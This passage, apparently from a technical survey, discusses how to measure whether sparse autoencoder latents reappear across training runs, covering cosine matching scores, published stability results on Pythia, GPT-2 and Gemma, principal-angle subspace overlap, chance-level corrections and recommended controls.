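The two scores can differ. Suppose run A has latents $a$ and $a'$, and run B has $b$ and $b'$. Between runs, the cosine is 0.9 for $a$ and $b$, 0.1 for $a'$ and $b'$, and 0.8 for the other two pairs. Both of A's latents are closest to $b$, so the mean maximum cosine is 0.85. The best one-to-one pairing matches $a$ with $b'$ and $a'$ with $b$, for an average of 0.80, even though $a$ is closer to $b$.

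On trained SAEs, the choice between Hungarian and nearest-neighbour matching makes little difference. Paulo and Belrose found that the Hungarian algorithm pairs the vast majority of latents with their nearest neighbours. Gerasimov and colleagues found that 97.8 per cent of the latents that counted as matched under either rule counted as matched under both.

The pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC) of Song and colleagues is the one-to-one score with an absolute value:

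$$\text{PW-MCC}(A, B) = \frac{1}{m}\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \big|\cos(d_i^A, d_{\pi(i)}^B)\big|.$$

The absolute value makes sense for methods whose codes can be negative, because flipping the signs of a vector and its code together leaves their product unchanged. SAE activations are never negative, so latents that point in opposite directions have different effects, yet PW-MCC would count them as a perfect match. PW-MCC can therefore be higher than the plain one-to-one score but never lower.

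All three scores are averages, so very different sets of matches can produce the same score. The average cosine is 0.8 if every latent has a cosine of 0.8, but also if half the latents match perfectly and the other half have a cosine of 0.6.

### Counting the latents that match

Paulo and Belrose count latents instead. They compute one Hungarian matching from the decoder vectors and another from the encoder vectors, which decide when each latent fires. A latent $i$ in run A is shared with latent $j$ in run B if

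$$\pi_{dec}(i) = \pi_{enc}(i) = j, \quad \cos(d_i^A, d_j^B) > 0.7 \quad\text{and}\quad \cos(w_i^A, w_j^B) > 0.7,$$

where $w_i$ is the encoder vector of latent $i$. The encoder condition makes the rule stricter than any decoder score, since two latents can add the same direction to the reconstruction but fire on different tokens.

A cosine of 0.7, which is an angle of about 46 degrees, is far above the 0.14 or so that random directions reach. Paulo and Belrose also found that the matched cosines form two clusters, one high and one low, so it is reasonable to divide them with a threshold. The share of matched latents still depends on the threshold chosen. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised theirs, fewer latents counted as stable and more as unstable in every type of SAE they tried, although the ranking of the types stayed the same.

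The threshold also affects which rotations the rule can detect. If two runs cover the same plane with four latents each, pointing in both directions along two perpendicular axes, every latent in one run is within 45 degrees of a latent in the other. Their cosine similarity is at least 0.707, so all the latents match by their decoder vectors, however far one set is rotated. In three dimensions, a direction midway between three perpendicular axes has a cosine similarity of only 0.58 with each, so the rule counts it as unmatched.

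With many runs, one can give each latent its own score. Gerasimov and colleagues pick one run as the anchor and count how many of the $N$ other runs contain a similar decoder vector:

$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_j \cos(d_i^{(0)}, d_j^{(k)}) \ge 0.7\Big\}.$$

The expression above estimates the latent's reappearance probability. The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and run 0 is the anchor. The paper calls a latent stable if the estimate is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. With 95 other runs, a stable latent reappears in at least 91 of them and an unstable one in at most 4. With only eight other runs, a stable latent would have to reappear in all eight and an unstable one in none.

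The average of $\hat p_i$ over all latents is the share of the anchor's latents that have a match in a typical other run. It is comparable to the share that Paulo and Belrose report, except that it ignores the encoder and allows several of the anchor's latents to match the same latent in the other run.

### How much two runs share

In their main experiment, Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of the sixth MLP (the feedforward part of a layer) in Pythia-160M, using 8 billion tokens. Two runs shared 42 per cent of their latents. For SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 latents each, two runs shared 30 per cent.

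They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia, for nine in total, and compared all 36 pairs. About 35 per cent of the latents in a run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42 per cent chance of reappearing in each run, only $0.58^8$, or 1.3 per cent, would be missing from all eight. Some latents must therefore reappear almost every time and others almost never. Paulo and Belrose also found that the share unique to one run falls slowly as they add runs, and that a curve that levels off above zero fits the decline better than one that goes to zero.

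Their other experiments changed one aspect of the training at a time:

- Larger dictionaries shared a smaller fraction of their latents.
- A higher $k$ in TopK SAEs also reduced the shared fraction.
- Longer training increased it.
- SAEs with an L1 penalty shared more than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity.

The last result fits the argument that an L1 penalty constrains the choice of basis more firmly than TopK does. It also helps explain why earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller SAEs trained with L1, found more than 90 per cent of latents shared between seeds. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the many local optima of the training loss, and suggest that TopK increases it by switching latents on and off abruptly.

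The 0.7 threshold doesn't account for all the disagreement. In a blog post on this work, EleutherAI, the research group both belong to, describes a looser rule that only requires the encoder and decoder matchings to pick the same counterpart. Under that rule, more than 30 per cent of latents still counted as different.

### Why Song and colleagues report better agreement

Song and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion with the same language model, Pythia-160M. They trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on layer 8 and got a PW-MCC of about 0.80 for TopK.

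Much of the contrast between 0.80 and 42 per cent comes from the use of different scores. An average cosine of 0.80 doesn't mean that 80 per cent of latents match. PW-MCC also ignores the encoder, so a latent can contribute a cosine of 0.9 to Song and colleagues' average and still fail Paulo and Belrose's rule, which takes the encoder into account.

The training also differed. Song and colleagues used a dictionary half the size, which should raise agreement according to Paulo and Belrose's results, and trained on the residual stream (the vector that passes from layer to layer) instead of an MLP's output. For each type of SAE, they tried a range of settings and reported the one with the highest PW-MCC over three runs, so their figure shows what careful tuning can achieve rather than what a typical pair of SAEs would score. However, they trained on only 500 million tokens, compared with Paulo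 and Belrose's 8 billion, which should lower agreement.

The choice of score probably doesn't explain all of these differences. Paulo and Belrose report an average similarity of 0.72 for latents whose two matchings agree and 0.33 for the rest, so their overall average must be below 0.72. However, that average appears to include encoder vectors, so it isn't exactly comparable to 0.80. Applying both scores to the same pair of SAEs would show how much of the gap is real, but no study cited here does this.

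Song and colleagues also found that agreement depends strongly on how often a latent fires. The average cosine between a latent and its counterpart was 0.51 for latents that fired fewer than about 2.4 times per million tokens and 0.96 for those that fired more than about 27,000 times. These two groups contained only 127 and 33 latents, but the average rose steadily through the three groups in between. Paulo and Belrose saw a less regular pattern. Their most frequent latents reappeared in all eight other runs and their rarest in none, but many unmatched latents fired more often than latents that always reappeared.

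Matched latents with a high cosine seem to have similar meanings. Song and colleagues had a language model write an explanation for each latent and rate the similarity of matched latents' explanations from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and pairs below 0.11 averaged 1.7. About 83 per cent of pairs were in the high group, which suggests that most latents in these two runs had a recognisable counterpart.

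Song and colleagues found TopK SAEs more consistent than ordinary L1 SAEs, whereas Paulo and Belrose found the reverse. Dead and rarely active latents may explain part of this conflict. Song and colleagues' L1 SAEs had a larger share of latents that hardly ever fired, which lowered their average consistency score. According to Brzozowski and Chung, Paulo and Belrose suggested in the public review of their paper that different rates of dead latents could account for some of the disagreement. This is plausible, but testing it requires removing dead latents from both kinds of SAE before scoring.

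Song and colleagues also studied dictionary size on artificial data, where they knew the true features. With 80 true features and 160 latents, the average cosine between true features and their matched latents was 0.95, but PW-MCC between runs was only 0.77. Several latents could represent the same feature about equally well, and different runs ended up with different ones. Two runs can therefore differ in many latents even when both have found nearly all the features. With 80 latents for 800 features, both scores fell, to 0.75 and 0.60, because the SAE had to leave most features out.

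### Reappearance across 96 runs

The 96 GPT-2 runs of Gerasimov and colleagues give the most detailed picture. The average reappearance probability was about 0.75. Many latents reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and relatively few were in between. Paulo and Belrose's nine runs implied the same division.

Gerasimov and colleagues also compared types of SAE, each with 16,384 latents, on the same layer of GPT-2. The table shows some of their results. Explained variance is the share of the activations' variance that the SAE reconstructs.

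| SAE type | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
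| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

BatchTopK applies the limit on active latents to a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more latents than others. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several values of $k$. JumpReLU learns a separate firing threshold for each latent.

These results match Paulo and Belrose's findings on both L1 and $k$. They also fit the idea that dead latents explain part of the conflict. A latent left at its random starting direction would almost certainly count as unstable, so an SAE with 0.3 per cent unstable latents can have very few such latents. In these SAEs, L1 is much more stable than TopK.

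Gerasimov and colleagues describe a trade-off between stability and reconstruction, because the L1 SAEs reconstruct less well at similar sparsity. That trade-off only partly explains L1's advantage. Some sparsity rules are more stable than TopK at the same reconstruction quality, although they use more latents per token. The L1 SAE with 91 active latents and the TopK SAE with 32 have nearly the same explained variance, yet the TopK SAE has about nine times as many unstable latents. JumpReLU with 93 active latents matches the explained variance of TopK with 80 and has about a third as many unstable latents.

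The effect of dictionary size is less clear than Paulo and Belrose's results suggest. A separate comparison by Gerasimov and colleagues covers TopK SAEs on three models, with 16,384, 32,768 and 65,536 latents. One of its GPT-2 settings also appears in the comparison of SAE types, where 9.8 per cent of latents were unstable and 52.2 per cent were stable. In the separate comparison the figures were 8.0 and 44.7 per cent, so a difference of a point or two between settings is only weak evidence of a real difference.

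The table below gives the percentage of unstable latents from this comparison across models and sizes.

| Model and layer | 16,384 latents | 32,768 latents | 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 21.9 | 16.1 | 8.8 |
| GPT-2, layer 7 | 8.0 | 6.6 | 5.1 |
| GPT-2, layer 10 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 6.2 | 9.6 | 46.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 2.4 |

In layers 4 and 7 of GPT-2, larger dictionaries have a smaller share of unstable latents. The stable share in layer 7 also falls slightly as the dictionary grows, from 44.7 to 43.2 per cent, so a larger share of latents is neither stable nor unstable. In layer 7 of Pythia, however, the unstable share jumps to almost half at the largest dictionary size, and Gerasimov and colleagues don't explain why. The layer often matters more than the dictionary size. In GPT-2 and Gemma 2, later layers generally have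 fewer unstable latents.

In the Pythia row, Gerasimov and colleagues classify 9.6 per cent of 32,768 latents as unstable, while Paulo and Belrose found that about 35 per cent had no counterpart in eight other runs. The figures can be roughly compared because the model and dictionary size are essentially the same, but the studies differ in the source of the activations, the amount of training and the encoder condition. The available results don't show how much each difference contributes to the gap.

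Gerasimov and colleagues varied the training length in their main GPT-2 setting from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The share of unstable latents fell at first, then levelled off at about 8 per cent. The share of stable latents kept rising, but more and more slowly. This suggests that the remaining unstable latents aren't simply undertrained, at least within this budget.

To check the score itself, they repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing about language. The share of stable latents fell sharply, and most latents were unstable. Automatic explanations of these latents could still score highly, so a convincing explanation does not guarantee that a latent will reappear in another run.

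### What a low score leaves open

Take a latent in run A that points along (1, 0, 0, 0), and suppose that run B has four latents in the same four-dimensional subspace:

$$\tfrac12(1, 1, 1, 1), \quad \tfrac12(1, 1, -1, -1), \quad \tfrac12(1, -1, 1, -1), \quad \tfrac12(1, -1, -1, 1).$$

Each of run B's four vectors has a cosine of 0.5 with A's latent, so A's latent has no match at a threshold of 0.7. But half the sum of the four vectors is exactly (1, 0, 0, 0), which is A's direction, so the subspace they span contains it and only the axes differ.

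Now suppose run B has only the first of these four latents, and all its others are perpendicular to the subspace. The best cosine is still 0.5, but B's span now captures only a quarter of the squared length of A's latent, so most of that direction is missing from run B.

In both cases, A's latent scores 0.5 on mean maximum cosine and fails the shared rule. If every other run looked like one of these two, the latent's reappearance probability would be zero.

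Real unmatched latents leave the same uncertainty. One latent in Paulo and Belrose's Pythia SAE responds to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its explanation predicts well where it fires. Its counterpart in the other run, with a cosine similarity of 0.10, responds to small groups of characters inside longer words. The second run may have no latents for these citations, or it may represent them with several latents that each point partly in the first latent's direction. Distinguishing these cases requires comparing the first latent with the span of many latents from the second run.

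## Measuring subspace overlap, with the controls it needs

Run B's whole dictionary spans the entire activation space, so the "many latents" must be a smaller group chosen before the comparison. That choice can affect the answer more than the formula does.

### Choosing the groups

The simplest choice is to take all the unstable latents in each run, as Gerasimov and colleagues do, but this treats them as a single population. If they belong to twenty small subspaces, their combined span could fill most of the activation space, and a single overlap score would reveal little about any one subspace.

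Comparing only the unstable latents also assumes that an unstable latent in one run is replaced by unstable latents in the other. Suppose both runs have stable latents along three perpendicular directions, and run A has an extra latent midway between them. The extra latent has no match in run B at the usual 0.7 threshold, yet its direction lies entirely within the span of run B's stable latents. A comparison restricted to unstable latents would miss this. Adding stable latents to run B's group solves the problem, but the larger group increases the overlap expected by chance.

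You can also group latents that fire together. If you feed both SAEs the same tokens, each latent produces a list of activations, and you can correlate these lists across runs regardless of where the decoder vectors point. Jedryszek and Crook (2026) use this approach on a model that predicts protein structures in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*. They start from one latent and take up to eight latents in each run whose firing correlates most strongly with it.

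This assumes that latents in the same subspace fire on the same inputs. They do if the SAE captures a manifold, but if it shatters the manifold, they fire on different inputs. When latents are sparse, this produces only a weak negative correlation. If two latents each fire on a fraction $p$ of tokens, always at the same strength and never together, their correlation is $-p/(1-p)$, or about −0.01 when $p$ is 1 per cent. Jedryszek and Crook require an absolute correlation of at least 0.15, which two such latents would reach only if each fired on at least 13 per cent of tokens.

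Latents can also fire together just because their topics occur together. Bhalla and colleagues try to separate the two causes with an Ising model. The model has a parameter for how readily each latent fires and a coupling for how strongly each pair is linked after accounting for all the other latents. Latents that capture a manifold together have positive couplings and latents that shatter it have negative ones, so strong couplings of either sign can define a group.

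One study tested five similarity measures on nine latents from Llama 3.1 8B, three each for colours, days and temperature. Ising couplings and conditional co-activation (how often one latent fires when the other does) separated the three concepts most cleanly. Decoder cosine and ordinary correlation did not separate them. Nine latents is a small sample, but the result is a reason not to rely on correlation alone.

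Clustering the decoder vectors requires no text. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* does this for a public SAE on Mistral-7B by linking every pair of decoder vectors with a cosine of at least 0.5 and treating each connected set as a cluster. It then divides the number of latents in each cluster by the number of dimensions needed to explain 80 per cent of the cluster's variance. The median ratio was 1.67. A different clustering method gave 2.18 for GPT-2. These ratios suggest that several latents often share a smaller subspace, but with the 80 per cent cutoff, even perpendicular vectors, which share no smaller subspace, would give a ratio between 1.25 and 1.5.

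Linking latents by cosine similarity works only if latents in the same subspace point in similar directions, but the vectors in a perpendicular basis have cosines of zero with each other. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead uses $k$-subspace clustering, which groups vectors by the low-dimensional subspace they lie close to, so perpendicular latents can share a cluster. However, this method can identify a four-dimensional subspace only if more than four latents lie in it, because any four vectors fit perfectly in some four-dimensional subspace.

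Clusters also vary in size, so their scores need different chance levels. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) reports that clustering SAE latents gave a few big clusters and many small ones. Comparing runs requires matching each cluster in run A to one in run B, and picking whichever overlaps most inflates the score. Two random four-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space have an expected overlap of about 0.005 on the measure defined below, but the best of 512 random candidates would typically reach about 0.012.

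Finally, one can start from a known concept, such as days of the week, and take the latents in each run that best reconstruct its activations. The subspace in which those activations vary then serves as a reference that comes from neither SAE. If run A's group of latents covers that subspace and run B's doesn't, run B's group is incomplete. But this method only works for concepts that someone has thought of and can vary in a controlled way. Gerasimov and colleagues found that many unstable latents respond to fragments of words, which researchers are unlikely to think of testing.

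The grouping rule should be the same for both runs and chosen before looking at the overlap. It also helps to apply the rule twice to one run, using different text each time. If the two resulting groups overlap only partly, a partial overlap between runs may come from the grouping rather than from a difference between the runs.

### Principal angles

Describing how two subspaces relate takes a set of angles, called principal angles, because subspaces can be close together in one direction and far apart in another. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle between the directions in each subspace that are perpendicular to the first pair, and so on until the smaller subspace has no directions left.

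To compute them, put an orthonormal basis (perpendicular unit vectors) of run A's span into the columns of a matrix $Q_A$ and one for run B's span into $Q_B$. If the spans have $p$ and $q$ dimensions, then

$$M = Q_A^{\top} Q_B$$

has $p$ rows and $q$ columns. Its singular values are the cosines of the principal angles.

To see why, we can write a unit vector in run A's span as $Q_A a$ and one in run B's span as $Q_B b$, where $a$ and $b$ are also unit vectors. The cosine between them is $a^{\top} M b$. Its largest possible value is, by definition, the largest singular value of $M$. Each later singular value is the largest cosine possible when $a$ and $b$ must be perpendicular to the earlier choices of $a$ and $b$, respectively. Choosing another orthonormal basis for either span rotates $M$ but does not change its singular values.

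The usual way to get $Q_A$ is to compute the singular value decomposition of a matrix $X_A$ whose columns are the group's decoder vectors. The decomposition gives perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the group's total squared length lies along them. The basis consists of the directions whose singular values are not practically zero.

Researchers compared neurons in this way before they compared SAE latents. Canonical correlation methods find weighted sums of neurons in two networks that correlate as strongly as possible over a set of inputs. These correlations are also cosines of principal angles, but the subspaces are spanned by vectors that list each neuron's activations across the inputs. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018) tested whether groups of neurons span the same subspace in networks that differ only in their starting weights. Their paper, *Towards Understanding Learning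 Representations*, reports less agreement than people generally expected. SAEs trained on the same layer are easier to compare because their decoder vectors already lie in the same space.

### From angles to a score

The usual summary is the mean squared cosine,

$$S = \frac{1}{\min(p,q)}\sum_i \cos^2\theta_i = \frac{\|Q_A^{\top}Q_B\|_F^2}{\min(p,q)},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. If you pick a random direction in the smaller subspace and project it onto the larger one, $S$ is the share of squared length that it keeps on average. It is 1 if the smaller subspace lies inside the larger and 0 if the two are perpendicular.

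$S$ measures how much of the smaller subspace lies inside the larger, so it can be 1 even when the groups differ in size. If run A's group spans 4 dimensions and run B's spans 40 that include those 4, $S$ is 1, although 36 of run B's dimensions have no counterpart in run A. Dividing by $p$ and by $q$ separately gives two one-way scores. In this example, they show that all of run A's subspace lies inside run B's, but only a tenth of run B's lies inside run A's. These scores suggest containment, as in feature splitting, but they could also mean that the grouping rule missed most of run A's group.

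The average also doesn't show how the overlap is distributed. $S$ is 0.5 if half the principal angles are zero and half are 90 degrees, but also if every angle is 45 degrees. The runs share half their dimensions exactly in the first case and none in the second. The list of cosines distinguishes these cases, so it's worth reporting along with the average.

Gerasimov and colleagues measure something slightly different, the share of one run's decoder vectors that the other run's leading directions capture:

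$$E_r = \frac{\|P_r X_B\|_F^2}{\|X_B\|_F^2},$$

where $P_r$ projects onto the top $r$ singular directions of $X_A$. Squared length is often called energy, so $E_r$ is the captured energy. With unit-length decoder vectors, it is the average share of squared length that run B's latents keep. Run B's own top $r$ directions capture at least as much of $X_B$ as any other $r$ directions can, so they provide a ceiling for each $r$.

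$S$ weights every dimension of a span equally, while $E_r$ gives more weight to dimensions in which the decoder vectors have more of their length. The two measures can therefore differ widely when a run contains near-duplicate latents. Suppose run A has the latents (1, 0, 0) and (0.99, 0.14, 0), and run B has (1, 0, 0) and (0.99, 0, 0.14). Every latent has a counterpart in the other run with a cosine of at least 0.98, and the captured energy is 0.99. But run A spans the plane of the first two coordinates and run B the plane of the first and third, so they share only a line and $S$ is 0.5. High agreement between single latents doesn't guarantee a high $S$, and removing near-duplicates first makes the score easier to interpret.

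Neither measure accounts for how strongly the latents fire. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, give a construction in which this matters. The activations all lie along one direction $v$. Run A represents $v$ with two latents, $\cos\theta\, v + \sin\theta\, u$ and $\cos\theta\, v - \sin\theta\, u$, where $u$ is perpendicular to $v$. When the two fire equally, the parts along $u$ cancel and leave only $v$. Run B does the same with another perpendicular direction, $u'$. (Each run needs a second pair, pointing the opposite way, to represent negative multiples of $v$.)

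If $\cos^2\theta$ is 0.1, every latent in run A has an absolute cosine of 0.1 with every latent in run B. The two spans share only $v$, so $S$ is 0.5, and the captured energy is 0.1, but the reconstructions are identical. To compare what the groups contribute, a researcher can instead sum each group's contribution to the reconstruction on each token, collect these vectors over many tokens, and compare their leading directions.

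### How many dimensions a group uses

The singular values also give the effective rank, the soft count of dimensions mentioned earlier for the GPT-2 runs. With $\sigma_k$ for the singular values of the group's decoder matrix,

$$\text{ER} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}.$$

Four perpendicular latents have an effective rank of 4. Two latents with a cosine of 0.99 span a plane but have an effective rank of about 1.28.

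Effective rank describes a single group, and two groups with the same effective rank can be perpendicular to each other. Effective rank also depends on the number of latents. By standard random matrix theory, 768 random unit vectors in 768 dimensions have an effective rank of about 80 per cent of the dimension, while 1,300 have about 90 per cent. Gerasimov and colleagues therefore draw samples of equal size before comparing stable and unstable latents. Without a third sample of random vectors of the same size, it's hard to tell whether the 80 per cent they report for stable latents is lower than random directions would give.

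### Four directions in 768 dimensions

Take a 768-dimensional space with perpendicular unit vectors $e_1, e_2, \dots, e_{768}$. Run A has four latents along $e_1$ to $e_4$. Run B has the same four latents as in the earlier four-dimensional example, which rotate run A's within their span:

$$b_1 = \tfrac12(e_1+e_2+e_3+e_4), \quad b_2 = \tfrac12(e_1+e_2-e_3-e_4),$$
$$b_3 = \tfrac12(e_1-e_2+e_3-e_4), \quad b_4 = \tfrac12(e_1-e_2-e_3+e_4).$$

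The signs form a 4-by-4 Hadamard matrix, a matrix of ones and minus ones with perpendicular rows. Run C instead tilts each of run A's latents towards a new direction of its own:

$$c_i = 0.5\,e_i + 0.866\,e_{i+4}, \qquad i = 1,\dots,4.$$

Every latent in run A has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with its closest match in run B, and also with its closest match in run C. The best one-to-one pairing also averages 0.5 for each run, so the usual scores for single latents are the same for runs B and C.

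For run B, $M$ is the Hadamard matrix divided by 2. The rows of $M$ are perpendicular and have length one, so $M$ is a rotation (possibly with a reflection) and all four singular values are 1. For run C, $M$ is 0.5 times the identity matrix, so all four singular values are 0.5.

| Comparison | A with B | A with C |
|---|---|---|
| Best cosine of each latent | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average one-to-one cosine | 0.5 | 0.5 |
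| Principal angles | 0°, four times | 60°, four times |
| Mean squared cosine | 1 | 0.25 |
| Expected for random subspaces | 0.005 | 0.005 |

Run C's score of 0.25 is about 48 times the chance level, but three quarters of the squared length of run A's latents lies outside run C's span. A score far above chance shows that two groups of latents are related. Concluding that they span the same subspace requires a score close to 1, or close to the best attainable score.

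### The chance level

The chance level in the table follows from a symmetry argument. A unit vector in $d$ dimensions has squared coordinates that add up to 1. If its direction is random, each squared coordinate is $1/d$ on average. Projecting the vector onto a fixed subspace of $r$ dimensions keeps $r$ of them, so the expected share is

$$\frac{r}{d}.$$

The result is the same whether the vector or the subspace is random, so two random $r$-dimensional subspaces have an expected mean squared cosine of $r/d$. This is about 0.005 for 4 dimensions out of 768, but 0.63 for 480.

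If the subspaces differ in size, the chance level of $S$ is $\max(p,q)/d$, as Delisle and Tan note. For the one-way scores, run B captures a share $q/d$ of run A's subspace by chance, so adding unrelated latents to run B's group raises its score without more agreement between the runs.

Subtracting the chance level and rescaling makes scores for different sizes comparable:

$$S_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{S - S_0}{1 - S_0},$$

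where $S_0$ is the chance level. The correction can change which result looks stronger. Delisle and Tan compare, across seeds, groups of latents that lean towards the direction in which the activations vary most. In GPT-2 the mean squared cosine was 0.683, and in Pythia-6.9B, a larger language model, it was only 0.274. But the chance levels were 0.592 and 0.029. The corrected scores are 0.22 and 0.25, so the overlap in GPT-2 is no greater than in Pythia once one allows for the size of the groups.

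Captured energy needs the same correction, and its ceiling is $E_r^{\text{own}}$, the energy that run B's own top $r$ directions capture. One can report $(E_r - r/d)/(E_r^{\text{own}} - r/d)$. For instance, if 100 directions from run A capture 0.40 of run B's energy, run B's own top 100 capture 0.45, and chance is 0.13, the corrected figure is 0.84. Run A's directions then capture 84% of the above-chance energy that the best 100 directions could.

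A significance test is a poor substitute for these corrections. For two random 480-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space, the score has a mean of 0.625 and a standard deviation of about 0.0007. A score of 0.635 would therefore be highly significant but still show almost no agreement beyond chance.

### What a cosine match implies about overlap

Suppose a latent $a$ in run A matches a latent $b$ in run B with cosine $c$. Projecting $a$ onto the line along $b$ keeps $c^2$ of its squared length. Run B's span contains that line, so projecting $a$ onto the span keeps at least as much. At the common threshold of 0.7, this guarantees only 0.49, so two latents can "match" while about half of $a$'s squared length lies outside run B's span.

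This gives a check on the grouping rule. If every latent in run A's group has a match above 0.7, but run B's group captures less than 0.49 of those latents' energy, the rule must have left some of the matches out of run B's group.

There is no similar guarantee in the other direction, because a latent without a match may lie entirely inside the other run's span. How low its cosines can go depends on the dimension of that span. If run B's latents include an orthonormal basis of an $r$-dimensional subspace that contains $a$, the squared cosines of $a$ with the basis vectors add up to 1. The largest must therefore be at least $1/r$, which means an absolute cosine of at least

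$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{r}}.$$

Any unit vector in a k-dimensional subspace has an absolute cosine of at least 1/√k with some vector in each orthonormal basis of that subspace. This bound is 0.707 for a plane, 0.5 for four dimensions and 0.125 for 64. Two orthonormal bases of the same plane therefore always contain a pair that a threshold of 0.7 counts as matched if the signs agree. A study that examines only unmatched latents can thus miss a rotation within a plane.

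### Where the measure is informative

Two runs that share a four-dimensional subspace, with four latents each, can easily have low cosines between their latents. This becomes difficult when the subspace has few dimensions and many latents. On a single line, two latents that point the same way have a cosine of 1. In a plane, eight evenly spaced latents leave no direction more than 22.5 degrees from the nearest one, so every latent from another run in that plane has a cosine of at least 0.92 with one of them.

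Crowding can produce chance matches even in subspaces with more dimensions. Suppose each run's $m$ latents point in random directions within the same $r$-dimensional subspace. A latent in run A then has an expected $mp$ matches in run B, where $p$ is the probability that two random directions in $r$ dimensions have a cosine of at least 0.7. With 1,300 latents in 13 dimensions, a latent has about 3.5 matches on average and no match in only about 3 per cent of runs. With 1,300 latents, the subspace needs about 25 dimensions before the chance of a match falls below 5 per cent. With 100 latents, it needs about 18.

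Real latents aren't scattered at random, so these numbers are a guide and not a bound. Two runs could concentrate their latents in different parts of a subspace, but that seems unlikely if both have to reconstruct the same activations there. If hundreds of latents share a subspace of a few dimensions and yet have low cosines across runs, they probably also have large components outside it. A rotation within the shared subspace can't explain such a result on its own. In Delisle and Tan's construction, 90 per cent of each latent's squared length lay outside the shared direction, which kept the cosines low.

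Large subspaces have the opposite problem, because they must share dimensions. For two 480-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space, the mean squared cosine can't fall below 0.4, and unrelated ones score about 0.63. A score of 0.7 drops to only 0.2 when corrected for chance. Only scores close to 1 would be convincing, and those are hard to reach because small amounts of noise in many directions lower the score.

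For groups of about 1,300 latents in 768 dimensions, the comparison is most informative for subspaces of roughly 25 to 100 dimensions. Below that range, crowding forces latents to match. Above it, the comparison gradually becomes less informative as the chance level rises from 0.13 at 100 dimensions to 0.25 at 192 and 0.5 at 384. A high score at 192 dimensions is still informative.

The unstable latents in GPT-2 have an effective rank of at least 450, far above this range. A researcher can compare only the group's top 100 directions, but these leave out a good part of the group, and the result doesn't apply to that part. Splitting the latents into smaller groups by firing pattern or concept is better, provided the splitting rule is sound.

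### Controls

To check the measurement itself, one can randomly rotate the decoder vectors of run A's group within their own span, then run the full procedure on the original and the rotated copy. The subspace score should be 1, while the cosines between individual latents should fall. Adding noise then shows how quickly the score drops. If each vector of an orthonormal basis receives a random error half its length, the score (the mean squared cosine) falls to about 0.8. With an error of equal length, it falls to about 0.5. A score of 0.8 between real runs is therefore consistent with a shared subspace and moderate noise.

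Random subspaces provide the chance level. The formula $r/d$ is enough when the groups are simple spans. When the procedure involves choices, such as a variable cut-off for small singular values or a search for the best partner, it's safer to simulate the chance level by putting random groups through the same procedure.

Random directions are still too lenient a comparison, because language model activations don't spread evenly over all directions. In several models that Delisle and Tan examined, a single direction accounts for more than 90 per cent of the variance in the middle layers. If decoder vectors lean towards such directions, latents from different runs will overlap even if they represent unrelated things. Suppose the same direction accounts for 10 per cent of the decoder vectors' average squared length in both groups, and the rest is spread evenly over the other 767 dimensions.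 Two unrelated latents then have an expected squared cosine of about 0.011, more than eight times the 0.0013 for random directions.

The remedy is to draw comparison subspaces from the activations. One version takes the top $r$ principal directions of the activations and measures how much of run B's group they capture. If run A's group captures no more than that, the overlap reflects the directions in which the layer's activations vary most and isn't specific to these latents. Another version draws as many random vectors as the group has latents, with the same covariance as the activations, and runs the whole procedure on them. Evidence that unstable latents share a subspace is convincing only if the overlap exceeds this activation-based baseline as well as $r/d$.

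Stable latents show how high the overlap score can go in practice. The runs agree on them individually, so their spans should also agree, apart from noise. The reference should compare 100 stable latents from run A with their matches in run B. If the two sets are sampled independently, most latents in one won't have their counterparts in the other, and the overlap will be low even though the runs agree. When the real groups are chosen by a rule such as firing together, the same rule should be applied to the stable latents, since it may fail to find the right partners even for them.

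The last control compares groups that shouldn't correspond, such as run A's latents for days of the week and run B's latents for colours. If these overlap as much as the two runs' latents for days, the score doesn't depend on the concept. For the group of all unstable latents, the equivalent control compares run A's unstable latents with an equally large sample of run B's stable latents. If run A's unstable latents overlap with these as much as with run B's unstable latents, there is no reason to think unstable latents occupy a region of their own.

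Comparing mismatched groups as a control matters most for latents that fire on the same tokens. Good reconstruction alone can force the spans of such latents to overlap between runs, as the proof by Nelson and colleagues implies. Mismatched groups from the same runs show how much of the overlap is specific to matched groups.

### Reading the two results together

The table below combines agreement between individual latents with subspace overlap. "Reference" means the score of matched stable latents, and "chance" means the highest score from random subspaces, activation-based subspaces and mismatched groups.

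| Do single latents match? | Subspace overlap | Most likely reading | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Close to the reference | The runs learned the same directions | Whether they started from different weights |
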